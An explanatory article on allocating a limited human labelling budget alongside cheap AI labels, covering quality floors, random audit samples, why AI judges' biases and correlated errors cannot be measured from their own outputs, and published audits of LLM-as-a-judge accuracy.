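# Where to spend a small human labelling budget when AI produces most of the labels

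## Human labels, AI labels and the idea of a quality floor

Data labelling means attaching a judgement to an item, such as a message, an image or a chatbot's answer, so that a machine-learning system can learn from it or a developer can test a system on it. Until a few years ago, people made nearly all of these judgements. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now make many of them at a small fraction of the price. A developer who can pay people to label only a small part of a dataset has to choose which items they label, and the right choice depends on whether the aim is to improve the labels or to measure their quality.

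A human label is a judgement that a person makes about an item without copying an AI's answer. It may be a class, a score or a preference. An AI label is the same kind of judgement made by a model, called the AI labeller. Counting errors also requires a reference label, which is the label treated as correct. It is usually an expert's label or one that several people agree on. People disagree often enough that the reference label is itself sometimes doubtful.

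### From a judgement to a trained model

One common kind of label is a preference between two texts. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of human and AI labels, gives the example of a Reddit post about a friendship of more than four years, with two candidate summaries. The first says the writer broke up with a best friend and asks whether to wish her a happy birthday. The second starts with the birthday question and drifts into the writer's worries about being too needy. The label is "1", meaning that the first summary is preferred. The two summaries and the label make a preference pair.

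A content-safety label applies to a single item. In the same study, people read a chatbot's replies and marked each as harmful or harmless.

Preference pairs usually go into a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. If the two answers in a pair score r₁ and r₂, the reward model's probability that the first is better is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Training adjusts the scores to minimise −q·log P − (1 − q)·log(1 − P) over all pairs, where q is 1 if the labeller preferred the first answer and 0 if the second. An AI labeller can also give a fraction, such as 0.6 for a mild preference. Reinforcement learning then changes the chatbot so that its answers score higher. A wrong label shifts the scores as strongly as a right one, but in the wrong direction. If the same error recurs across many pairs, the chatbot earns reward for answers that match it.

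Developers can use safety labels to train a classifier, which estimates the probability that a new message is harmful and can serve as a filter. They can also keep the labels out of training and use them to score a model. For example, Lee and colleagues' human raters judged 64% of replies harmless before reinforcement learning, 76% after training on human preferences and 88% after training on AI preferences. If an AI had rated the replies instead, its mistakes would have directly affected those percentages.

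### How AI labels came to replace human ones

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preference labels valuable. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The technique became famous with ChatGPT, and collecting human preferences was a large part of its cost.

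In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a language model did part of the labelling. The developers wrote a list of principles, and the model picked whichever of two answers better fitted a given principle. The paper introduced the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The reward model still learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, and the paper did not compare the two directly.

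Lee and colleagues ran that comparison. Their AI labeller, from Google's PaLM 2 family, read instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then took the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2" as its preference. Because the order of the candidates affected the choice, they ran each pair twice with the order swapped and averaged the results. The baseline was the same small model before reinforcement learning, already fine-tuned to write summaries. Human raters preferred summaries from the AI-feedback model to the baseline's 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-feedback model. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither gap was statistically significant. (Training on both kinds of label together brought no gain over human labels alone.)

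These results are about the finished chatbot and are much weaker evidence about the labels. On summarisation, the AI labels agreed with the human ones 78% of the time, but the researchers had kept only pairs on which the human had a strong preference. Agreement across all pairs, including close calls, may well have been lower. The reward model trained on AI labels also matched fewer held-out human preferences than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3%), yet raters liked the resulting summaries equally well. PaLM 2 is long out of date, and a current model would probably agree with people more often. Still, the results show that a set of labels can be good enough for a training run without anyone having established its error rate.

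AI feedback has since become a default method in training language models, though Lambert says that it has not fully replaced human data and that companies still regard human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more labels tends to average out noise but doesn't remove bias, so if AI labels all share the same systematic error, a million of them are no better on that point than a thousand.

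### What a label costs

At 2023 prices, Lee and colleagues put an AI preference label at $0.06 and a human one at $0.67. The AI figure assumes GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with 830 tokens of prompt (a token is a word or part of a word), 61 tokens of written reasoning and two passes per pair:

2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = $0.057.

The human cost figure is based on the price of Google's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words, and an average of 304 words for a post and its two summaries. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller.

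AI prices have since fallen sharply. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, describes a series of cuts, including 80% off GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, in July 2026. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for bulk work such as classification, at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI has listed GPT-6 Luna at the same prices as Haiku. Its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 and $40, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*.

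Human labour, by contrast, has become more expensive, at least at the top of the market. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, claimed average pay of $86 an hour. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* gives the company's average as $105, and a Swedish report, Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, gives it as $111.

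Most labelling pays far less. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers in early 2026, compiled from job sites. The median of 3,262 advertised rates in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) was $50 in December. CBS News reported that Mercor offered generalists the same rate to review and annotate AI output. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25, and Dagens PS relays workers' accounts of pay near €3 an hour. Nearly all of these figures are advertised rates or company claims, and they cover what the worker receives, excluding any fee the platform charges its client.

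The table converts the rates into a price per preference label. The AI rows still use the 2023 token counts, and the human rows use an assumed three minutes per pair.

| Labeller | Rate | One preference label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | $30 / $60 per million tokens | $0.057 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 per million tokens | $0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 per million tokens | $0.009 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 per million tokens | $0.0002 |
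| Generalist | $50 an hour | $2.50 |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 an hour | $20 |

The human rows are roughly consistent with Lambert's estimate that a human preference label in 2026 costs $1 or more per prompt, and sometimes above $10. The AI rows depend on how much the model writes. At 1,000 tokens of reasoning per pass, a label from Opus 5.5 would cost about $0.047, not far below GPT-4's price in 2023. Anthropic's half-price rate for jobs that can wait would lower the cost.

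In 2023 a human label cost about 11 times as much as an AI label. Under the table's assumptions, a generalist's label now costs about 275 times as much as one from Opus 5.5. A budget of $10,000 buys 1.1 million labels from Opus, 4,000 from generalists or 500 from attorneys. At that ratio, nobody will pay people to label all of a large dataset, so teams have to decide how to use the 500 or 4,000 human labels they can afford.

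### Average quality and a quality floor

A quality floor is a stated upper limit on the share of wrong labels in a dataset, along with a stated probability that the limit holds. For example, "at most 3% of these labels are wrong, with 95% confidence." An estimate of average quality, such as "these labels are about 98% accurate", doesn't show how far off it might be.

Suppose one team checks 50 randomly drawn labels against reference labels and finds 1 wrong, while another checks 1,000 and finds 20 wrong. Both can report an error rate of 2%, but at 95% confidence the first team can rule out only error rates above about 9%, while the second can rule out anything above about 2.9%. Many dataset makers know less than either team. They know that the AI labeller did well on some public test, but they have checked none of its labels on their own data. Those labels may be excellent, but their makers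 can't put an upper limit on the error rate.

An average also doesn't show where the errors are. If 1,000 messages out of 100,000 concern self-harm and the AI labeller gets half of those wrong, they add only half a percentage point to the overall error rate. The dataset could still meet its overall quality floor, so a developer who cares about self-harm messages needs a separate floor for them, checked on a separate sample.

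A quality floor may be optional for training data, but it is closer to necessary for a test set. Lee and colleagues got good summaries from training even though the AI labels often disagreed with the human ones. In a test set, if as many as 5% of the reference answers could be wrong, a gap between one model at 91% and another at 93% may reflect errors in the labels rather than a difference between the models.

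### Where a few human labels can go

A developer can send people the hard cases, which are items that the AI labeller is unsure about or likely to get wrong. Lambert describes recent work in which challenging items go to people for accurate labels and AI feedback covers the rest. This is attractive because each human label has a good chance of replacing a wrong AI one.

People can also produce adversarial examples, which are items written or chosen because they make a model fail. Much of the expensive expert work consists of producing these. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough that the model gets them wrong, and then correct its answers. Such items can teach a model things that ordinary data would not, but they can't show how often it fails in ordinary use, because only items it gets wrong are collected.

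The remaining use is an anchor set, a small set of items with reference labels for measuring or correcting the AI labeller. To support a claim about a whole dataset, the anchor set should be an audit sample, in which every item in the dataset had a known, non-zero chance of selection. A plain random draw is the simplest case.

Human labellers can improve a dataset by correcting its hard cases, but measuring its error rate takes a random sample. An error rate estimated from the hard cases alone would be badly wrong. Suppose an AI labeller has sorted 100,000 messages into harmful and harmless and given each label an uncertainty score, meant to show how likely the label is to be wrong. Among the 10,000 labels with the highest scores, 30% are wrong (3,000 errors). Among the other 90,000, 2% are wrong (1,800 errors). These 1,800 are confident errors, meaning wrong labels with low uncertainty scores.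 The true error rate is 4,800 in 100,000, or 4.8%.

The developer can afford 500 human labels and spends them all on hard cases. People find and fix about 150 errors, which is a good return for the money. But the 30% error rate among these cases is more than six times the true rate for the whole dataset. If the developer instead assumes that the 90,000 confident labels, which nobody checked, are all correct, the estimate is 3%, which is too low. A better calculation can't fix this, because the developer has no human labels for the confident cases. If 10% of the confident labels had been wrong, the dataset's error rate would have been 12%, and the 500 hard cases would have given the same results.

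A random sample of 500 labels would contain about 24 errors. That yields few corrections, but it gives an estimated error rate of 4.8% with a 95% upper limit of about 6.7%, which provides a quality floor. The developer could also draw 250 labels at random from the hard group and 250 from the rest. People would then fix about 80 errors, and weighting each group's error rate by its share of the dataset would still give the right total: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%. With these numbers, the split sample also gives a slightly more precise estimate. An audit sample can therefore lean heavily towards hard cases, provided that the confident labels keep some known chance of selection.

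## Why AI labels cannot prove their own accuracy

Suppose an AI labeller sorts 100,000 messages into harmful and harmless. The messages include 10,000 sarcastic threats, and the labeller marks them all as harmless. In world A, the developer's reviewers would agree that sarcastic threats are harmless. In world B, they would call them all harmful. The labeller also gets 2,000 of the other messages wrong in both worlds, so its error rate is 2% in world A and 12% in world B.

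The messages, the AI labels and the uncertainty scores are identical in the two worlds. A developer can average the uncertainty scores, reword the question and run the model again, or ask it to review its own answers, and the results will be the same in both worlds. Any formula that turns those results into an error rate must therefore give the same figure for both, so it will be wrong in at least one. But human labels differ between the worlds. A reviewer who labelled 100 messages drawn at random would find about 2 wrong AI labels in world A and about 12 in world B.

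Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it predict exactly the same data. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it will fit those values equally well. To find the error rate, a developer needs reference labels or an assumption about how the labeller makes mistakes.

### Separating a judge's bias from real quality

Language models that compare answers tend to favour long or elaborate ones, and developers often try to estimate this bias and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that the comparisons alone can't support such an estimate. They modelled an AI judge's choice between two answers as

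P(first answer wins) = σ(θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is an answer's quality, and x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The number c measures the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, and κ measures its bias toward whichever answer comes first. Without c and κ, the formula is the same as the reward model's in the previous section.

Ignoring position, if a terse answer has quality 2, an elaborate one has quality 1, and c is 1.5, the elaborate answer's advantage is 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the judge picks it about 62% of the time. An unbiased judge (c = 0) would pick the elaborate answer equally often if that answer had quality 2.5, because its advantage would again be 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The judge's choices are the same in both cases, even though the terse answer is better in the first and the elaborate answer is better in the second.

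The same substitution works for any number of answers. Choose any number δ, add δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract δ from c. In each comparison the two changes cancel:

(θ₁ + δx₁) − (θ₂ + δx₂) + (c − δ)(x₁ − x₂) = θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂).

The comparison probabilities stay the same as long as the sum θ + cx does, so the comparisons reveal only this sum, which is the answer's apparent quality. A developer can, however, test for position bias by showing the same two answers in both orders. The answers' qualities stay fixed, so any change in the verdict comes from position or chance.

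Xu and colleagues also checked the result on real verdicts. They collected comparisons from four open-weight models (which anyone can download) on 48 pools of answers. For each pool, they fixed c at a range of values, refitted the other parameters each time, and recorded the likelihood, which is how probable the best fit made the observed verdicts. The likelihood was flat, with its logarithm varying by 0.0000 across the range. It was just as flat for the largest pools, which had 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest. This follows from the algebra for any judge that fits the statistical model, however capable.

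Standard software will still produce an estimate of c, because it starts from a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible. In the model that Xu and colleagues studied, the prior treats quality as unrelated to elaboration, so the software attributes most of the apparent quality that accompanies elaboration to bias. If elaborate answers really are better, correcting for this supposed bias removes real quality.

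### When correction helps

To find out when correction helps, Xu and colleagues made answers of known quality by combining true and false statements they had written about the Moon. Each pool had 30 answers, all with the same number of statements. An answer's quality was its number of true statements minus its number of false ones. They then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to about half of the answers, chosen without regard to quality. Exactly five answers in each pool had no false statements, and the researchers counted how many of those five appeared in the top five of the judge's ranking. The table gives the results for seven of the fifteen judges.

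| Judge | Pools | Share of top five found, uncorrected | Corrected for elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Correction helped five cheap judges by 0.20 to 0.32, though only Llama and Qwen had enough pools for a statistically significant result. It did not help the frontier judges, which already ranked the answers perfectly. This result is weak evidence that frontier judges are unbiased, because most of them had three pools or fewer and the questions were easy. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance.

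Xu and colleagues had arranged for elaboration to be unrelated to quality, and the gains depended on this. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, people tended to rate longer summaries higher, and correcting for length reduced the share of top summaries found from 0.52 to 0.43. A developer who has only the judge's comparisons can't tell which situation applies.

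### Two ways to get the missing information

Xu and colleagues propose, as one remedy, a small anchor set of preference pairs with trusted labels. The developer ranks the answers with and without the correction, and switches it on only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one. They tested this rule with five judges on 60 pools, drawing 100 different anchor sets for each pool. With five anchors, the rule wrongly switched the correction on twice in 6,000 decisions. With ten or more, it never did, but 60 pools are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 6%.

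The rule needed more anchors to gain the benefit of correction than to avoid its harm. Where correction would have helped, the rule switched it on 22% of the time with five anchors and 59% with 40. Xu and colleagues put the cost of 40 anchors at about $0.14, but those labels come from a stronger AI judge, whose accuracy the developer would have to take on trust. At the $2.50 estimated earlier for a generalist's label, 40 human anchors would cost $100. One anchor set can serve many pools, as long as they involve the same judge and kind of task.

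The other remedy needs no trusted labels. The developer writes a terse and an elaborate version of each answer, with the same content. Because the two versions have the same quality, θ cancels when the judge compares them. This leaves c + κ when the elaborate version comes first and −c + κ when it comes second, so swapping the order separates c from κ. When Xu and colleagues specified in the fitting software which versions belonged together, the log-likelihood was no longer flat. It varied by 10.8 in the smallest pools and by 172.7 in the largest, so additional comparisons now added information about the bias.

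Paired versions work because the developer knows, independently of the judge's verdicts, that the added words carry no content. They measure only the biases the developer thought to test. If a judge accepts a false statement about the Moon as true, it will do so in both versions, and the mistake will remain in the estimate of quality. Anchors can expose such a mistake if their labels come from someone who knows the statement is false.

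### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The best counterargument is that if several labellers make independent mistakes, you can work out how accurate each one is from how often they agree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) used this idea to estimate the error rates of observers compiling patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Later papers, including *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014), applied it to machine-learning classifiers.

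For labels with two classes, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give an exact formula for three labellers. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the labellers' accuracies. Labellers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. If their errors are independent, their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Write u = 2p − 1 for each labeller, so that u is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfect accuracy. The agreement rate then simplifies to

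2a₁₂ − 1 = u₁u₂.

The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include labeller 1, and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair, gives

(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1) = (u₁u₂)(u₁u₃) / (u₂u₃) = u₁².

If each labeller is better than chance, u₁ is the positive square root, so labeller 1's accuracy is p₁ = (1 + u₁)/2. For example, if every pair agrees on 68% of items, each 2a − 1 is 0.36, so each u is 0.6 and each labeller is 80% accurate. Two labellers aren't enough to determine accuracy, because if they agree on 68% of items, both could be 80% accurate, or one could be 95% accurate and the other 70%.

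This is a real answer to the two-worlds argument, and it needs no human labels. But it depends on the errors being independent.

### What happens when labellers share mistakes

Now take three labellers, each 80% accurate, that are all wrong on the same 10% of items. Those items account for half of each labeller's errors. The other half fall independently on the remaining 90% of items, where each labeller is wrong one time in nine. Any two labellers agree on all of the shared mistakes, and on the remaining items they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

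a = 0.1 + 0.9 × [(8/9)² + (1/9)²] = 0.822.

The formula gives u = √(2 × 0.822 − 1) = 0.803, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90.1%, but the true accuracy is 80%. The extra agreement inflates the accuracy estimate, so the estimated error rate is only about half the true rate.

The developer can't detect the problem by looking more closely at the labels, because three independent labellers with 90.1% accuracy would produce exactly the same label counts if the two classes were equally common and the errors fell evenly on both.

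| | Independent errors | Shared errors on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of each labeller | 90.1% | 80% |
| Agreement between any two | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Unanimous items per 1,000 | 733 | 733 |
| Unanimous items that are wrong | about 1 | about 101 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who keeps unanimous labels and sends only disagreements to people. The unanimous labels would be nearly perfect if errors were independent, but if errors were shared, about 14% of those labels would be wrong and nobody would check them. A person who labelled 50 unanimous items chosen at random would find about 7 errors in the shared case and probably none in the independent one.

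Adding more labellers doesn't solve the problem if their errors can depend on one another in any way. Platanios and colleagues count 2^N − 1 unknown error rates for N labellers, one for each labeller and one for each group that might err together. Each agreement rate gives one equation, and there are only 2^N − N − 1 of them, so there are always N fewer equations than unknowns. Three labellers give 4 equations for 7 unknowns, and ten give 1,013 equations for 1,023 unknowns.

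Platanios and colleagues deal with the shortfall by choosing the solution with the least dependence between errors. Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on two real datasets. In one of these, some classifiers categorised noun phrases by their spelling and others by the words around them, so their mistakes may well have been fairly independent. The same can be true in medicine. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a comparison of genetic tests, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors.

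Agreement between AI labellers is weaker evidence of accuracy because they learn from overlapping text and often follow the same labelling instructions, so they can make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that three frontier AI judges from different companies made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

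A developer may not be able to check reliably for independence before relying on it. Medical statisticians have tried, using models that treat a patient's true condition as unknown. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four diagnostic tests, two of which had correlated results in people with the disease. They fitted a model that assumed independence and applied three standard checks. The checks identified the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. The model also tended to overestimate how often the correlated tests detected the disease, typically by about 9 percentage points.

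A developer can instead try to model the dependence, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does for AI judges. Such a model may describe the judges better, but it replaces one assumption about their errors with another. Okkaoglu and colleagues note that a model allowing for every pairwise dependence usually becomes non-identifiable again.

### What a few verified items add

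A small number of trusted labels can be far more useful than their share of the dataset suggests. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a theoretical explanation. In its setting, a fraction α of a large dataset comes from the distribution the developer wants to learn. The rest can be anything, including data an adversary chose, and the developer doesn't know which data to trust.

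If α is one half, the good and bad data may look equally coherent. For example, half of a dataset's labels might follow the developer's definition of "harmful" and the other half a different one. An algorithm might recover both definitions, but it can't determine which one the developer intended. Charikar and colleagues therefore let the algorithm return a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to correct. For estimating an average, the list's length is on the order of 1/α, so it stays short even when most of the data are bad.

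The developer then uses verified items to choose from the list. With m candidates, the number of verified items needed grows only as log m, because each item can eliminate a share of the wrong candidates. In some settings a single verified item is enough, since the untrusted data have already ruled out most possibilities.

How much this helps with a labelling budget depends on how far the candidates differ. If two definitions of "harmful" disagree on 5% of messages, a developer who labels messages at random needs 59 labels for a 95% chance of including one on which they disagree. A developer who can see both definitions could choose such a message and decide between them with one careful label. Targeted labelling therefore needs far fewer labels to choose between known candidates, but it doesn't measure the error rate of the chosen one.

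The theory also assumes that some fraction of the untrusted data is good, and AI labels can violate that assumption. In world B, the AI labeller marks every sarcastic threat as harmless, so the labels contain no correct examples of such threats for an algorithm to find. Human labels could reveal the mistake, but people would also have to supply the right rule.

The guarantees are weak for classification, too. For linear classification, a simple way of predicting labels, Charikar and colleagues' bound allows an excess loss on the order of 1/√α, which is never below 1. Giving every item a 50% chance of belonging to each class achieves a loss of about 0.69, so they describe the bound as essentially vacuous. Even for averages, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists. One can use verified items to pick the best candidate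 on such a list, but that candidate will still be inaccurate.

### When truth comes from somewhere else

Some labels don't need a human judgement on each item. A developer can run a program to see whether it returns the right output for a given input. Proof-checking software can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the last, and anyone can compare a temperature forecast with a thermometer reading. The Moon answers could be checked in a similar way, because Xu and colleagues knew how many true statements they had put into each one.

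Logical rules can also expose errors without revealing the right answer. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that some categories exclude each other. If nothing can be both a city and a fruit, and one classifier labels a phrase as a city while another labels it as a fruit, at least one is wrong. But two labels that satisfy the rule may still both be wrong.

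Each of these checks covers only part of what a developer may care about. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. A valid proof may establish a slightly different statement from the one the mathematician had in mind. People usually decide what to test or measure, but they can decide once and apply the check to thousands of items. No comparable check exists for whether a reply is kind or whether a summary leaves out what matters most to its reader. To learn the error rate of labels like these, a developer needs people to judge some of the items.

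## What audits of AI labels have found

Researchers audit AI labels by comparing them with reference labels for the same items. Some audits found the AI labels too unreliable to use, while others found them closer to the consensus than a typical person's labels. Much of this difference is due to the task. Most audits used models that have since been replaced, so current models may well make fewer errors.

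### Tasks that need local or expert knowledge

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla social-media comments that people had sorted into six classes, such as violence, harassment and not hateful. GPT-4o mini scored an F1 of 42% on comments about politicians. F1 combines the share of a class's items that a model finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right, and a perfect score is 100%. Larger models weren't reliably better than small ones, and some models changed their labels when the prompt told them to answer as a man instead of a woman. All 17 models, which include GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5, are now outdated. People often disagree about hate speech, so the reference labels may account for part of the gap between the models' scores and 100%.

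In expert subjects, a model may also have to grade answers to questions that it would get wrong itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) covers the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik, a Polish model, scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded answers, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'. These models are outdated too, but any judge can have this problem when grading answers to questions beyond its knowledge. A developer could ask an expert to write the correct answer and show it to the judge, which would then only have to compare two texts. The same expert answer could be used to grade thousands of replies to that question.

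### Measured biases

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors of knowledge from biases. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 lacks knowledge or attention, while one that has the knowledge to identify the right answer but picks a wrong one because it is longer has a bias.

To measure biases, the researchers took pairs of answers for which people had already marked the better one. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite many of the pairs so that the worse answer gained an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as length or neat formatting, and the better answer lost it. For other biases, they left the answers unchanged and either told the judge that most people preferred the worse one or swapped the order of the two answers. They also tested identity cues by adding a sentence to the better answer that stated the writer's race or gender. Their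 benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, has 4,504 pairs covering 12 biases.

The main measure is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong when the researchers add a bias. The table gives this share for eight of the 18 judges, separately for each of four biases. Accuracy after adding a bias is calculated from the researchers' counts of changed verdicts. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct verdicts lost, all biases | Length | Formatting | Majority opinion | Race |
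|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 81.8 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 78.5 | 11.8 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 79.3 | 12.3 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 25.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4 | 78.2 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 22.6 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.8 | 65.5 | 22.2 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 47.6 | 35.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 21.7 |
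| Prometheus 7B | 66.1 | 46.1 | 42.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 25.2 | 30.1 |
| Skywork Reward V2 (Llama 8B) | 83.0 | 81.5 | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 | n/a | 21.1 |

Every judge in the table is now outdated, but the trend is encouraging because the stronger general-purpose models lost only 10% to 12% of their correct verdicts, compared with 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their accuracy fell by less than that, because some of their wrong verdicts became correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct, so its accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from correct to wrong and 118 from wrong to correct, and its accuracy fell by 21.5 percentage points.

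An average can still hide a serious weakness. o4-mini lost 30.5% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer was longer, and 25.5% when the better answer mentioned the writer's race. High accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't guarantee low bias either. Two reward models, Skywork Reward V2 and another built on Llama 3.1, were almost equally accurate (83.0% and 83.1%), but Skywork lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23.3%.

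Zhou and colleagues used an AI to filter the human preferences that serve as reference labels in this benchmark. After the rewriting, they dropped any pair on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice no longer matched the human label, which removed 209 of the 500 length pairs. The rewriting had presumably changed which answer was better in some of these pairs, but in others the added length may have led Gemini to choose the worse answer. If so, the benchmark understates any bias that Gemini shares with the judges under test.

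The researchers also trained judges to resist these biases. After training, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B lost 10.8% of its correct verdicts, down from 26.9%, and its accuracy on the original pairs barely changed (71.8% before and 72.1% after). This gain is measured against the benchmark's own labels, so the same caveat about Gemini's role in choosing them applies.

### Judges that correct themselves

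Some judges can reduce their biases without training. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. In the first, the judge receives a warning about a particular bias before it compares the answers. In the second, called self-debiasing, the judge reviews its verdict for that bias and then decides again. The researchers tested seven biases, with 500 items for each.

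Self-debiasing improved the score in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. When the wrong answer was longer, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 94.0% to 98.6% and Gemma's from 76.4% to 91.6%.

Invented citations were harder to resist. In this test, the wrong answer cited a study that didn't exist and the correct answer cited nothing.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning beforehand | Self-debiasing |
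|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Claude initially got 106 of these items wrong. Self-debiasing fixed 28 of them and the warning fixed 62. In its review, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

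Yin and colleagues measured most of these gains with reference labels. For six of the biases, they counted how often the judge chose the correct answer, mostly on questions with published answers in subjects such as school mathematics and science. For position bias, they counted only how often the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. A judge can do that by choosing the same wrong answer twice, so the improvement shows greater consistency but not necessarily greater accuracy.

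Some of the gains are also too small to mean much. Claude's score against confidently worded wrong answers rose from 99.0% to 99.4%, a difference of two items out of 500. Repeating the same self-debiasing procedure for position bias gave 91.8%, 91.2% and 92.6%, so a change of about one point can come from chance.

Naming the bias also helped. When the researchers asked Claude to look for any systematic bias, without saying which, its score on the length test rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%. When they listed all seven possible biases, the score was 97.8%. A developer may not know which biases matter in a new dataset and, as the previous section explained, the judge's own comparisons can't show whether a correction removed bias or real quality. Yin and colleagues had an answer key, so they could tell that the revised verdicts were better. A developer without one would need an anchor set to check.

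Different judges can also have the same weakness. All three models scored lowest on invented citations, although different companies built them. All three would misjudge about 3% of these items if their errors were independent, and 21% if their errors overlapped as much as possible. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges often make mistakes together, which suggests that the 3% figure is too low.

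### When an AI label can replace a human one

An AI labeller can make mistakes and still be as good as the person a developer would otherwise hire. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test for this that doesn't need expert reference labels. At least three people and the AI label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items. The researchers then check whether the AI agrees with the group about as well as each member does.

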